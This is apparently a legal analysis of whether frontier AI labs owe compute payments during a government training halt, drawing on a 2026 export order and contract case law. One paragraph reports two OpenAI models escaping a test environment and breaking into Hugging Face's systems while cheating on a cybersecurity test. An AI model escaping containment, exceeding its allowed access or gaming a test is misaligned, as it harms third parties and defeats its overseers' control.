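Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 2026, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cyberdefense partners. Three days later, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

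The licence requirement covered exports, re-exports and "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. The rules treat such a release as a shipment to the person's home country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as covering foreign nationals anywhere, including the company's own employees.

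Anthropic chose to cut off American customers, which the order did not require. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company did so because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic left its other models running. On June 26, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

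In a contract dispute, a court would probably accept the wider shutdown at first as a reasonable way to comply, because Anthropic faced criminal penalties and could not separate the users it had to exclude from those it could keep. The argument would weaken with time, because given three months, a company could build an identity check or offer the model only to vetted American organizations. A court might therefore excuse the first week of a total shutdown but not the tenth.

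The same gap could arise under a training ban. Suppose a law forbade training runs above a compute threshold, and a lab stopped all its training because it could not yet reliably measure the compute its runs used. Stopping for a few weeks would look like caution, but after six months the provider could fairly say that the lab had chosen not to do permitted work.

The June order gave Anthropic no good reason to withhold payment for compute. Anthropic could keep training and use the same chips to serve its other models. Foreign employees lost access to the two restricted models, which may have slowed some research, but that did not prevent Anthropic from using the capacity or paying for it.

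### If a court later holds the order invalid

The legal basis of the June order was doubtful. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses in particular countries, yet the order covered foreign nationals of every country. A central objection in the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is that someone who uses a model over the internet never receives its source code or its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Mayer Brown adds that the Commerce Department's export office issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote access to cloud software as outside export control.

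Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week after the company sued, and no court appears to have ruled on the order's validity since.

A company that obeyed the order would not automatically lose its excuse if a court later struck the order down. Under the official commentary to the commercial code, the test is whether the company believed in good faith that the regulation was valid, and general acceptance in the trade is the best evidence of that belief. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law that the American Law Institute published in 1981, similarly does not require the order to be valid. The party must, however, have acted in good faith and, where appropriate, tried to avoid the order's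 application.

Anthropic would probably pass this test. It publicly objected to the government's evidence and process, but called the directive legal and complied. It then worked with officials to get the directive lifted and trained a new safety classifier to block the behavior that had worried them. Unlike McDonnell Douglas, however, Anthropic couldn't cite an industry practice of complying, because the directive went to only one company.

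A lab would have a much weaker excuse if it obeyed an order to save money after its lawyers had advised that the order was void. A provider would look for that advice, although legal privilege might keep it out of court. Once a judge suspended or struck down the order, any lab that stayed paused would be doing so by choice.

### Can a lab cause its own excuse?

Under the Restatement, an event excuses a party only if it makes performance impracticable "without his fault". Fault includes deliberate wrongdoing, negligence and breach of contract. The force majeure clause in the OpenAI agreement sets a similar condition.

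The classic case on self-induced events is *Maritime National Fish v. Ocean Trawlers* (1935), from Nova Scotia. A fishing company had chartered the trawler *St. Cuthbert*, which used a kind of net that required a licence under Canadian law. The company operated five such trawlers and applied for five licences, but the minister granted only three and let it choose the boats. It left out the *St. Cuthbert*, then claimed that the lack of a licence had ended its duty to pay for the charter. The Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, ordered it to pay because its own choice had left the boat without a licence.

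If a regulator let a lab keep training at half its former level, and the lab moved that training to its own data center, leaving a provider's servers idle, the provider could cite this case and would have a good argument. The decision does not bind a New York court, and American commercial law gives a seller facing a shortage more leeway by letting it allocate its supply fairly among its customers. By analogy, a lab would be safer if it spread the cut across its providers and recorded how it did so.

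A provider could also dispute the lab's excuse if an incident at the lab led to the order. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Spencer Fane, no one had instructed them to do this, and they were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. If regulators had responded by ordering OpenAI alone to stop training, a provider could have argued that careless containment had caused the order. OpenAI would then have had to defend its security practices to keep its excuse.

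The oil company Occidental's dispute with Libya shows how a company can provoke a government order more directly. Occidental had promised oil from Libyan wells to the Japanese trading company Nissho-Iwai. According to Case Briefs Co's *Nissho-Iwai Co. v. Occidental Crude Sale*, Occidental refused to pay money it owed Libya, and Libya then acted against it. A company in that position has to explain why it could not have prevented the government's action by paying its debt.

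A general law would be harder to attribute to one lab. Congress might cite the Hugging Face incident when banning training everywhere, but it would be making its own judgment about the whole industry. OpenAI's provider might still argue that the July break-in led to the law. A provider whose customer had no such incident couldn't make that argument, even under an identical contract.

The June order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest compute providers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's tests showed that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. If a similar report led to a training halt, it would be awkward for the provider to claim that the lab was to blame. But the provider could fairly reply that reporting a security flaw is responsible conduct and that the lab built the safeguards.

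Lobbying is the weakest basis for claiming that a lab was at fault. Anthropic has said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process, and its chief executive later proposed principles for such a law. If Congress passed one, a provider could argue that Anthropic had asked for the event it now relied on as an excuse. But a company that petitions for a law does not control whether legislators pass it, what it forbids or when it takes effect. Treating lobbying as fault would also penalize labs for supporting regulation, since they would lose an excuse that labs opposing it would keep.

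The aviation case supports this reply, because the Fifth Circuit treated the government's demands as compulsion even though the industry had helped work out the informal priority policy and had received something in return. RF Systems had also negotiated the terms of its own withdrawal from Iran.

But a lab that privately asked an agency to order it to stop, in terms its own lawyers had drafted, would have much more control over the result than a lab that testified for a general bill. If it asked for the order to escape an expensive contract, a New York court could also find that it had breached the duty of good faith implied in every contract.

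Keeping a commitment to the government secret could also weaken a lab's excuse. In the Second Circuit's *L. N. Jackson & Co. v. Royal Norwegian Government* (1949), the Norwegian government had agreed to join a US shipping scheme and later failed to carry a customer's cargo because doing so would have brought serious reprisals. Judge Learned Hand, dissenting, would have accepted that excuse if the customer had known of the agreement when it signed its contract. A compute provider can hardly claim ignorance of the White House accord, which is public, but it might be able to if a lab had privately promised officials to halt training at some level of capability.

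### Did the lab accept a risk it could foresee?

In 2026, labs endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter on the speed of frontier development. Against a lab that signed a compute contract after that, a provider could argue:

1. When the lab signed, it could foresee that a government might halt frontier training.
2. A party that can foresee an event can bargain for a term that deals with it.
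3. A party that could have bargained for such a term, and did not, has accepted the risk.
4. The lab must therefore pay during the halt.

The first premise depends on when the contract was signed. CoreWeave signed its agreement with Meta in December 2023, nine months after an open letter organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It announced its contract with OpenAI in March 2025. A provider could argue that these customers knew people wanted a pause, but many laws that people want never pass. A lab that signed after June 12, 2026 could not say that federal action against a commercial model was unheard of. If it had already endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", it would also have to explain that endorsement.

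Quinn Emanuel advises companies resisting a force majeure claim to examine the other side's board papers, financing documents and public disclosures for signs that it knew of the risk. A compute provider examining a lab's files might find a detailed plan for a training ban, or it might find only general remarks about regulation, in which case the lab could still argue that nobody expected a twelve-month ban.

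Order forms complicate the before-and-after comparison. A lab might have a master agreement from 2025 and an order form from late 2026, and either could be the relevant contract. For the later purchase, a court would have good reason to ask what the parties knew when they signed the order form, because that is when the lab committed to the new payment. The fishing company in *Maritime National Fish* renewed its charter after the licensing law already existed, although the Privy Council decided the case on the company's choice of boats.

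The second premise is true, but it applies equally to the provider, because cloud companies read the same letters and newspapers. If a ban on supply stopped CoreWeave from delivering, OpenAI could ask why CoreWeave had not bargained for better protection.

Courts disagree most about the third premise. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), a California decision that the Fifth Circuit cited in the aviation case, Justice Roger Traynor presumed that a party accepts foreseeable losses unless evidence shows otherwise. The Restatement is more cautious, since it recognizes that the parties may have assumed an event would not happen even if they actually foresaw it. In *Transatlantic Financing v. United States* (1966), a federal appeals court in Washington likewise held that recognizing a risk does not necessarily show who agreed to bear it. People leave foreseeable events out of contracts because they think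 the events are unlikely, or because they can't agree on a term and want to close the deal.

New York courts are less forgiving when a contract doesn't address the event. In *Kel Kim*, the skating-rink case, the state's highest court limited impossibility to events that a party could not have foreseen or guarded against in the contract. If a lab signed a contract in late 2026 that didn't mention a pause, a New York judge could reject its impossibility defense on that ground alone, and the reasoning in *Transatlantic* would be only persuasive authority.

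Foreseeability matters less when a clause names government action. The Fifth Circuit held that McDonnell Douglas did not have to show that the events listed in its clause were unforeseeable, because the parties had already agreed what would happen if they occurred. But it read the clause's general words as covering only unforeseen events. In *Harriscom*, the court enforced a force majeure clause that the parties had included because they already doubted that trade with Iran could continue.

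OpenAI's agreement lists government restrictions but ends the list with "any other similar unforeseeable event". CoreWeave could argue that "other" means every event on the list must be unforeseeable. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *United States v. Brooks-Callaway* (1943), where a construction contract excused delays from "unforeseeable causes" and gave floods as an example. The Court held that the contract did not excuse delays from floods the contractor should have expected. CoreWeave's argument would be weaker because "unforeseeable" appears only at the end of the list in OpenAI's agreement.

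Winning that point would help OpenAI terminate or get a refund if CoreWeave stopped delivering, but the payment carve-out would still apply to the monthly fee. OpenAI accepted the risk of paying through a government halt in writing, so CoreWeave would not have to infer that acceptance from a letter or a date.

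## Would impossibility or impracticability excuse payment?

Unlike OpenAI's agreement, another lab's contract may not settle who pays during a government halt. That lab would have to rely on general contract law and would probably argue impracticability first. That argument is difficult because the contract requires the lab to pay, and a ban on training would leave payment lawful and no more expensive than before.

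### What the lab would have to prove

Section 261 of the Restatement discharges a party's duty on four conditions:

1. An event after signing makes that party's performance impracticable.
2. The parties contracted on the basic assumption that the event would not happen.
3. The party seeking the excuse was not at fault.
4. Neither the contract's language nor the circumstances put the risk on that party.

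Section 264 makes the second condition easier to meet when the event is a government order. Under the text in Reed Smith's *Governmental regulations or orders* (2020), if complying with a "domestic or foreign governmental regulation or order" makes a duty impracticable, the order counts as an event the parties assumed would not happen. An EU order would therefore count just as a US order would.

The third condition depends on the lab's conduct, and the fourth depends on the contract and perhaps on what the lab could foresee. A lab that met both would still fail the first condition. Section 264 wouldn't help, because it applies only when an order makes "the performance of a duty" impracticable, and a training ban limits how the lab may use the servers but doesn't change its duty to pay.

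Courts that apply the modern test ask how much harder performance has become. The federal appeals court in *Transatlantic Financing Corporation v. United States of America* treated performance as impracticable when it is possible only at "an excessive and unreasonable cost". The lab in the invented example owes $10 billion a year during the ban, the same amount as before. New York courts often state a stricter test. A Manhattan decision (New York Courts, 2023) limits the excuse to objective impossibility, where something has destroyed the subject of the contract or the party's means of performing.

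A buyer in a similar position lost in Iowa. Krug, an Ohio equipment company, ordered a $149,700 gear box for a pilot-training centrifuge that was going to Iraqi Airways. In August 1990, after the gear box was finished, the United Nations embargoed Iraq. Krug refused delivery and claimed impracticability under the commercial code. Justice Harris (1993), writing for a unanimous Iowa Supreme Court in *Power Engineering & Manufacturing v. Krug International*, rejected the defense. The embargo stopped shipments to Iraq, but it did not prohibit an American company from buying a component from an American manufacturer. Krug had to pay the remaining half of the price.

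The court also relied on the manufacturer's ignorance of where the gear box was going. A lab could distinguish the case on that point, since a cloud provider knows roughly what a frontier lab does with tens of thousands of linked chips. But the provider's knowledge would not make it harder for the lab to pay.

### An order that stops the provider from supplying

If the order forbids the provider from supplying compute, section 264 plainly applies to the provider's duty to supply it. The lab could not recover damages for having to find compute elsewhere, but it would normally stop paying because it would no longer receive the compute.

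This result goes back at least to the English case *Taylor v. Caldwell* (1863), which Open Casebook's *Impossibility, Impractability, and Frustration* reprints. Two promoters agreed to hire a London music hall for four days of concerts at £100 a day. Fire destroyed the hall six days before the first concert. The court excused the owners from providing the hall and the promoters from paying for it. The promoters sued for what they had spent on advertising and preparations but recovered nothing. A lab that had hired engineers and written software for a particular cluster would probably have to absorb such costs too.

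A lab that rents the building itself has a less certain excuse, because the landlord hands over the premises at the start of the lease. In *119 Fifth Avenue Inc*, a New York tenant had taken a three-year lease solely to sell Japanese, Chinese and similar goods. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, a federal official padlocked the premises because enemy nationals owned most of the tenant's stock. The tenant moved out and stopped paying rent. The judge called the closure "absolute impossibility" but refused to rule for either side without a trial, because it was still unclear whether the closure had completely defeated the lease's purpose and whether the parties could have anticipated it when they signed during a limited national emergency.

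Some equipment leases go further and make rent due whatever happens to the machines, so the lab would still owe rent after a supply ban.

### An order that forbids the payment

The lab would have its strongest case if the order made the payment itself illegal. In December 1988, the construction company Centex promised John Dalton $750,000 if it bought a group of Texas savings institutions he had found. Six days later, federal regulators approved the purchase on condition that the new savings bank paid no finder's fee, directly or indirectly. Centex completed the purchase and never paid Dalton.

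Justice Gammage, writing for the Texas Supreme Court in *Centex Corp. v. Dalton* (1992), applied sections 261 and 264 and held that Centex owed Dalton no fee. The regulators' condition covered indirect payments, so it applied to Centex as the new bank's parent company. The court also held that foreseeability made no difference, because Centex could not both pay Dalton and obey the regulators.

Three of the nine justices dissented in *Centex Corp. v. Dalton*. Justice Mauzy objected that Centex had received a windfall at Dalton's expense, and would have let Dalton seek an equitable remedy for the value of his work. The majority replied that Dalton had never asked for one and that the ban on indirect payments would probably have blocked it. A provider would have the same complaint as Dalton if the lab had used its servers for months before an order barred payment.

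Excluding payment from the force majeure clause would probably not defeat this excuse, because a court could hardly order a lab to make an illegal payment. If the government's order covered indirect payments, an award of damages might be unlawful too.

But a government that wants to stop training has little reason to ban payment for compute, because it can forbid the training itself. Sanctions are more likely to ban payment, for example if a government sanctioned a provider's owners during a diplomatic crisis.

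### A ban that ruins the lab

If investors stop funding the lab after the ban and it cannot raise the $10 billion, settled New York law would not excuse it from paying. In *407 East 61st Garage v. Savoy Fifth Avenue Corporation* (1968), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, considered a five-year contract under which a garage parked cars for guests of the Savoy Hilton and paid the hotel's owner 10% of its storage charges. The hotel lost money and closed in June 1965, with more than three years of the contract left. The owner argued that staying open had become economically impossible.

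The court held that financial difficulty does not excuse performance, "even to the extent of insolvency or bankruptcy". The owner's losses were therefore no defense if it had impliedly promised to keep the hotel open for five years, and the court sent the case back for a trial on that question.

The opinion limits impossibility to cases where an act of God, a superior force "or … law" destroys the means of performance. A lab would quote the reference to law and could argue that a ban destroyed the business it had meant to pay from. A New York judge would probably answer that the lab's means of paying is money, which the ban did not outlaw. If every law that reduced a debtor's income counted, the exception would leave little of the rule.

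An official declaration of financial emergency did not excuse New York City's board of education, which cancelled several contracts during the city's financial crisis in the 1970s. The board argued that the state legislature had declared an emergency, but the court in *Pettinelli Electric Co. v. Board of Education* quoted the hotel case and rejected the defense as legally insufficient. Law360's *2 NY Contract Cases Highlight Limits Of Impossibility Defense* reports that a federal court in Manhattan held more recently in *Lantino v. Clay*, a dispute between gym operators and their employees, that financial difficulty alone cannot support the defense.

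The same rule applies when lenders or investors withdraw. Chest of Books' *Insolvency As Discharge*, from an older treatise, describes a buyer who remained bound by his promise to provide the money for a land purchase, even though a financial panic prevented him from getting it. The textbook on Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains that impracticability applies when "the thing cannot be done", not when only the party who promised it is unable to do it. A lab that lost its funding would get no relief under this test, because another company could still pay the invoice.

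A costly regulation is not a prohibition either. Quinn Emanuel cites *Macalloy v. Metallurg* (2001), in which a New York appeals court found no force majeure where a company had voluntarily shut its plant because environmental rules were expensive. A lab that stopped training because new security requirements doubled the cost would have the same problem. Bankruptcy might reduce what the provider collects, but it would not excuse the debt under this doctrine.

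### How long an excuse lasts

General law offers mostly temporary relief for a temporary obstacle such as a twelve-month ban. Under section 269, quoted in Frank Burke Mediation's *ADR & Conflict Management Strategies* (2017), temporary impracticability suspends a duty while the obstacle lasts, and the law firm Seyfarth likens the section to a pause button. The duty ends only if performing it afterwards would be "materially more burdensome" than it would have been without the interruption.

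If the ban binds only the lab, section 269 does not excuse it from paying, because paying never became impracticable. The section matters when an order stops the provider from supplying compute. Suppose the supply ban covers the second year of the five-year contract in the example. The provider owes no compute that year, but it must normally resume supply in year three, and the lab must then start paying again. Neither side could end the contract because of the ban, unless the contract had a termination right such as the one OpenAI gets after 30 days.

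The Restatement sets no fixed period after which a suspended duty ends. The California case *Autry v. Republic Productions* (1947) shows what courts consider. The army drafted the film actor Gene Autry in 1942, which stopped him from making the films he had promised a studio. When he left the army in 1945, he asked a court to release him from the contract. The court did so because his career had been interrupted for a long time and inflation had greatly reduced the value of his agreed pay. LawShelf, a legal education site, gives a simpler example. A builder who expected to spend $800,000 on a $1 million house falls ill for six months. His duty to build does not revive when he recovers, because the cost has risen to $1.3 million.

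A provider could try to use these examples after a supply ban, but it would have to show that the ban itself had made the remaining years harder. If electricity became more expensive in year three, the provider would have faced that cost without the ban. It would have a better argument if the ban had cut off its income and, as a result, it had lost its building or lenders had taken its chips.

The lab would find it harder to use section 269 to avoid paying. The halt would not increase a $10 billion payment due in year three, and inflation, which hurt Autry, would make it slightly easier to pay. The chips would have aged even without the halt, which weakens any objection from the lab that they are now a year older.

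The parties might also disagree about the year lost to the halt. If the contract runs to a fixed date, the lab pays for four years of compute, or $40 billion. If the contract is for a fixed quantity of computing hours, the provider could argue that the halt only postponed them and that the lab still owes the full $50 billion. The provider would then have to supply the last of those hours in year six, at costs it had not planned for, which might put it in a position more like the builder's in LawShelf's example.

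If a temporary order barred *payment*, invoices for compute the provider had already delivered would generally fall due when the order ended. A lab that had received every server throughout a twelve-month payment ban could face a $10 billion bill at the end. It would have difficulty arguing that the bill was a new burden, because it would have had a year to set the money aside.

### If the order blocks only part of the capacity

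Under Section 270, a party that can still do part of what it promised must do that part if it would still be substantial, counting any reasonable substitute. The party must also do that part if the customer agrees, within a reasonable time, to perform its own side in full and lets the party keep whatever it has already received.

If an order made the provider switch off 10% of its servers, the other 90% would almost certainly be substantial, so the provider would have to keep supplying them. If the provider had to switch off the 60% that the lab used for training, the remaining 40% might not be substantial. Read literally, section 270 would then let the lab demand that 40% only if it agreed to pay the full $10 billion.

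A lab would avoid that result by arguing that the contract is divisible, meaning each part of the service has its own price. Compute contracts that charge per server per month fit this description fairly well. The lab could then demand the 40% for $4 billion, which is also what OpenAI's negotiated wording would produce.

The lab cannot make a similar argument about its own duty to pay under a training ban. It may have lost 60% of its planned use, but it can still pay the full fee. Section 270 could reduce the payment only if the order prohibited part of it, for example by barring labs from paying for training compute.

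### Buying chips instead of computing services

Some labs also buy hardware, and different law governs those purchases. Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have enacted with variations, governs sales of goods, and chips are goods because they are movable. A lab that rents access to a provider's servers is mainly buying a service, so the general contract law in the Restatement applies. When a contract includes both goods and services, courts usually ask which predominates.

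The code's rule on impracticability is section 2-615. New York's version, published by the New York State Senate as *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions* (2014), excuses late delivery or non-delivery "by a seller". It covers a seller that complies in good faith with a government order, so a chipmaker would have a straightforward defense if an order barred it from shipping. The section does not mention a buyer that no longer wants the chips.

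Official Comment 9 to the section, reprinted in the D.C. Council's *§ 28:2-615*, gives some buyers an argument for being excused. A manufacturer that orders fuel or raw material without reference to a particular project has made an ordinary market deal, and it must pay even if its plant closes. But the exemption "may well apply" to a buyer if both sides would reasonably understand the purchase to depend on a definite venture. Examples include a supply contract for a particular construction project and a subcontract for war supplies that the seller knows depends on a main contract the government can terminate.

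A lab might order $2 billion of standard chips for delivery to whichever data centers it later chooses. That is a general purchase, and comment 9 would leave the lab bound. The lab might instead order a $2 billion cluster that the seller designs with it for one named training project, under a contract that ties the delivery dates to that project's schedule. If a ban then forbade the project, the lab could argue that the seller had knowingly sold into a specific venture.

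Even the second order might not qualify. The seller would answer that the lab could resell the chips or use them to serve customers, and that the contract never made payment depend on permission to train. Comment 9 also provides only that relief may be appropriate, and the official comments are persuasive rather than binding.

Iowa's courts apply section 2-615 to buyers, but in the gear box case the court still required Krug to show that its *own* performance had become impracticable. Comment 9 seems more generous, since the buyer in its examples could presumably still pay. A buyer relying on the comment is arguing that the purchase no longer serves its purpose, which is close to frustration of purpose. A chip buyer in New York would need to persuade a court to extend the section to buyers and then to follow the comment rather than the Iowa court's stricter approach.

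The code has a separate rule for a regulation that blocks the agreed means of payment, such as a particular kind of bank transfer. Under the text in the Iowa Legislature's *Iowa Code 2017, Section 554.2614* (2017), the seller may withhold delivery unless the buyer offers a commercially equivalent way to pay. If the regulation provided another way to pay, a lab could not keep chips without paying for them just because the agreed transfer was blocked.

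### Does a force majeure clause displace these doctrines?

A lab whose contract has a payment carve-out might argue that the carve-out limits only the force majeure clause, so the lab can still claim impracticability under general law. The provider would reply that the parties had already decided who would bear the risk, so the general-law defense doesn't apply.

Section 261 supports the provider because it does not excuse performance when the contract's language indicates otherwise. Quinn Emanuel advises that a force majeure clause "may prevent" a party from relying on impracticability, impossibility or frustration. The firm also cites *Simon Property Group v. Regal Entertainment Group* (2022), in which a Delaware court required a cinema chain to pay rent even though the government had shut the mall where it rented space. The court enforced a force majeure clause that broadly allocated the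 risk of unforeseeable events to the tenants.

The lab can also cite *Kel Kim*, the skating-rink case, to argue that a force majeure clause does not automatically displace the general doctrine of impossibility. The Court of Appeals considered the clause and impossibility as separate defenses and rejected both on their merits. It would not have needed to discuss impossibility if the clause had automatically displaced the doctrine.

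For goods, comment 8 to section 2-615 describes the section as providing "a minimum beyond which agreement may not go". A chip buyer that qualified under comment 9 could argue that no carve-out can take away its relief entirely. That argument is hard to reconcile with the section's opening words, which let a seller assume "a greater obligation". Comment 8 also allows the parties to agree to more liability, in the contract or through the circumstances of the deal. A court would more likely use the comment to reject an unreasonable reading of a vague clause than to strike out a clear clause.

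The authorities are easier to reconcile when read according to what each clause covers. *Kel Kim*'s clause did not cover the insurance shortage, so a separate impossibility argument remained open. OpenAI's clause lists government restrictions and excludes payment from the relief, so it covers both the event and the duty to pay. A New York court would probably treat that as a decision to leave the risk with the customer. Meta's clause protects only CoreWeave, so Meta could more plausibly argue that it can still rely on the general law.

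Winning that argument would not help Meta much under impracticability, because Meta could still pay. It would help more under frustration of purpose, which does not require a lab to show that payment has become difficult.

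## Would a training ban defeat the purpose of the contract?

A lab claiming frustration of purpose would admit that it could still pay but argue that the ban had destroyed the value of what it was buying.

The doctrine began with *Krell v. Henry* (1903), a Court of Appeal case. In June 1902, C. S. Henry agreed to pay £75 for the daytime use of a flat in Pall Mall, London, on the two days when King Edward VII's coronation processions were due to pass it. He paid a £25 deposit. The King then fell seriously ill, the processions were postponed, and Henry refused to pay the remaining £50. He could still have used the flat, and neither of the two letters that formed the contract mentioned a coronation. But the owner had advertised windows for viewing the processions, and the judges treated the view as the foundation of the contract for both sides, so Henry did not owe the £50.

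Lord Justice Vaughan Williams contrasted Henry with a passenger who hires a cab to Epsom at a high price on Derby Day. If the race is cancelled, the passenger must still pay, because the race is only the passenger's reason for the trip and any other cab would have done. The passenger could also still insist on the ride, whereas Henry could not have insisted on the flat if the King had died before the coronation.

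A lab under a training ban looks more like the passenger. It would still want its servers to answer customers' queries during the ban, and a provider that refused to supply the servers would be in breach.

The same court made a customer pay in another coronation case that summer, *Herne Bay Steamboat v. Hutton*. Hutton had hired a steamboat to take passengers to see the King review the navy and to cruise around the fleet. The King's illness cancelled the review, but the fleet was still there to see, so Hutton still owed the hire fee. Under a training ban, a lab that buys compute for training and for serving customers would likewise lose one of the two things it wanted.

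### Whose purpose, and how broadly to describe it

The American version is in section 265 of the Restatement, which Justice Shin (2023) quotes in *Inland Commercial Real Estate Services, LLC v. ASA EWC, LLC*, a Massachusetts case about a waxing salon. A party's remaining duties end when an event substantially frustrates its principal purpose, provided that the party was not at fault, both sides made the contract on the basic assumption that the event would not happen, and the contract has no contrary term. These three conditions also apply to impracticability. Under the official comment, the purpose must be so basic that both sides understood the deal would make little sense without it.

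Every large provider knows that frontier labs train models, but that knowledge is not enough, just as the cab driver's knowledge of the Derby was not enough. The lab has to show that the provider also treated training as the basis of the deal, perhaps because the two companies designed the cluster for training or used it to set the price.

The result may depend on how broadly a court describes the contract's purpose. In a wartime case that FindLaw reproduces, a tenant ran a hotel whose guests were largely Japanese residents, and the government removed those residents from the area. The trial judge found that the parties had intended a Japanese hotel and released the tenant. The California appeals court disagreed, because the lease showed only that the parties wanted a hotel. A compute provider would similarly argue that the lab's purpose was to run an AI business, which a training ban allows,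 while the lab would argue that it was to build the next model.

A lab bound by OpenAI's terms with CoreWeave would find it hard to argue for the narrow description, because clause 2(a) covers the lab's business generally.

### Wartime limits on cars and neon signs

In August 1941, William Murphy leased a site in Beverly Hills, California, for five years to sell and service new cars. By his estimate, new cars made up 90% of his sales there. On January 1, 1942, less than a month after the United States entered the war, the federal government halted new-car sales. Within three weeks it again allowed sales to people in military work and other priority buyers. The landlords offered to lower the rent and let Murphy use or sublet the site for any legitimate business, but he left in March.

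In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), a unanimous California Supreme Court held that the tenant, Murphy, still owed the rent, less what the landlords earned from new tenants. The government had restricted car sales without banning them, and Murphy was still selling new cars at another location. Justice Traynor, writing for the court, required a tenant to prove that the event had "totally or nearly totally" destroyed the value of the lease. He worried that a looser test would encourage tenants to abandon leases whenever wartime rules cut their profits.

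Courts took the same approach to other businesses that wartime rationing had damaged. The Supreme Court of California applied Traynor's principles to a tire shop that could still sell tires on a restricted basis. In New Mexico, Justice Brice wrote the opinion in a case about a five-year lease that allowed the property to be used only as a filling station. The tenants had closed the station in 1942 because of gasoline rationing and the freeze on cars and tires. Traynor cited that decision as support for holding tenants to their leases.

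A lab's best wartime precedent is *20th Century Lites, Inc. v. Goodman* (1944). In September 1941, Herman Goodman leased neon signs for 36 months because his drive-in restaurant was partly hidden on a side street. From August 5, 1942, the government banned outdoor lighting between sunset and sunrise. Goodman offered to return the signs and stopped paying. The sign company replied that customers could read the signs in daylight and that he was free to light them then, though he had never done so. Judge Kincaid held that the contract had ended because the order prevented Goodman from using the signs for their "primary and principal purpose", even if incidental uses remained.

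A lab that uses most of a provider's capacity for training could rely on those words. But Kincaid's decision came from a lower California court five months before *Lloyd*, in which Traynor wrote that he knew of no appellate court that had excused a tenant who could still achieve part of the lease's purpose. Using a neon sign in daylight was worth very little to Goodman, whereas serving customers brings in most of a lab's revenue.

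Kincaid also distinguished an earlier case in which the customer had bought electricity for delivery to a particular piece of land, and a fire destroyed the factory there. The customer remained bound because it could rebuild or find another use for the power, a choice Goodman did not have. Bare servers are more like electricity than a neon sign, since the customer decides what to run on them.

Leases from Prohibition offer an even closer comparison for a lab with mixed uses. When the United States banned alcohol sales, a California court released a tenant whose lease allowed only a saloon. Another tenant, who had leased space for a saloon and cigar store, had to keep paying rent. Traynor accepted that Prohibition had destroyed the main purpose of the second lease, but the tenant could still sell cigars and sublet space for shoe-shining. A compute provider could argue that if cigar sales were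 enough to preserve that lease, a worldwide business in AI services is more than enough to preserve a compute contract.

### The split over COVID closures

State governments closed thousands of businesses in 2020, and many tenants claimed that the closures had frustrated their leases, but most lost. The clothing company Gap rented two stores at 59th Street and Lexington Avenue in Manhattan under a 2005 lease. Starting March 22, 2020, New York State barred non-essential businesses from using staff on site. Gap stopped paying rent in April. Stores could offer curbside pickup from June 8 and admit shoppers at half capacity from June 22.

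In *The Gap Inc. v. Ponte Gadea New York LLC* (2021), the United States District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected Gap's frustration claim. The court applied New York authorities that require the event to be "wholly unforeseeable" and to leave the contract valueless to one party. Gap had offered curbside pickup at the two stores in dispute and used them to store goods and fill online orders. It had also reopened other Manhattan stores under the same health rules. The judge concluded that Gap had closed the two stores as a business decision.

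A lab could weaken its own claim in the same way. Suppose it moved the work of serving customers to its own data center during a training ban, left a provider's machines idle, and then claimed the ban had made those machines worthless. The provider would have a strong argument that the lab had chosen which machines to leave idle.

The court's treatment of foreseeability may be worse for labs. Gap's lease defined force majeure to include government controls in a public emergency, but it used that term only to give Gap more time to fix non-monetary defaults, not to excuse rent. The judge nevertheless held that the definition showed the parties had foreseen a government closure. OpenAI's and Meta's agreements with CoreWeave both list government action, so CoreWeave could use this reasoning to defeat a frustration claim by either company, even though Meta's clause protects only CoreWeave.

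Some tenants have won in New York. The court in Gap's case mentioned one who could not open a restaurant for almost three years because the area had no public sewer, and another who leased an office in a building certified only for housing. Neither could carry on the planned business there at all.

The state appeals court for Manhattan has been at least as strict. Gap also leased flagship stores in Times Square until 2032, and in *Gap, Inc. v 44-45 Broadway Leasing Co. LLC* (2022) the court denied relief because the closure had not "completely deprived" the company of the stores' intended use. The court held that frustration "is not implicated by temporary governmental restrictions on in-person operations" (quoted in New York Appellate Digest, 2022). A Manhattan trial judge would probably apply the same reasoning to any temporary ban that left a business partly open, even if a lab argued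 that a training ban has nothing to do with in-person shopping.

Mayer Brown's *COVID-19 and Frustration of Purpose* (2021) describes a case the tenant won. Judge Kenneth Salinger excused Caffé Nero, whose Boston lease allowed only a sit-down café, from paying rent while Massachusetts barred indoor dining. According to NEREJ, a New England real estate journal, Salinger also held that the lease's force majeure clause did not address frustration of purpose. That holding would help a lab whose force majeure clause excludes payments, because it treats being unable to perform and no longer getting anything in return as separate excuses.

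But Caffé Nero's victory is weak precedent even in Massachusetts. The tenant in the waxing-salon case relied heavily on it, and Shin said it was not binding. That salon had closed for three months, more than three years into a ten-year lease. Her court considered the length of the closure and of the lease, when in the lease the closure came, whether the tenant kept the premises, and whether it could use them for something else. A lab that kept using its servers during a ban would do badly on the last two points.

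### How much capacity would a ban leave idle?

The research organization Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $2 billion going to serving users and $5 billion to research and training. Most of that $5 billion paid for experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models. Tom's Hardware estimated Anthropic's serving share at 27% at most for the first half of 2026.

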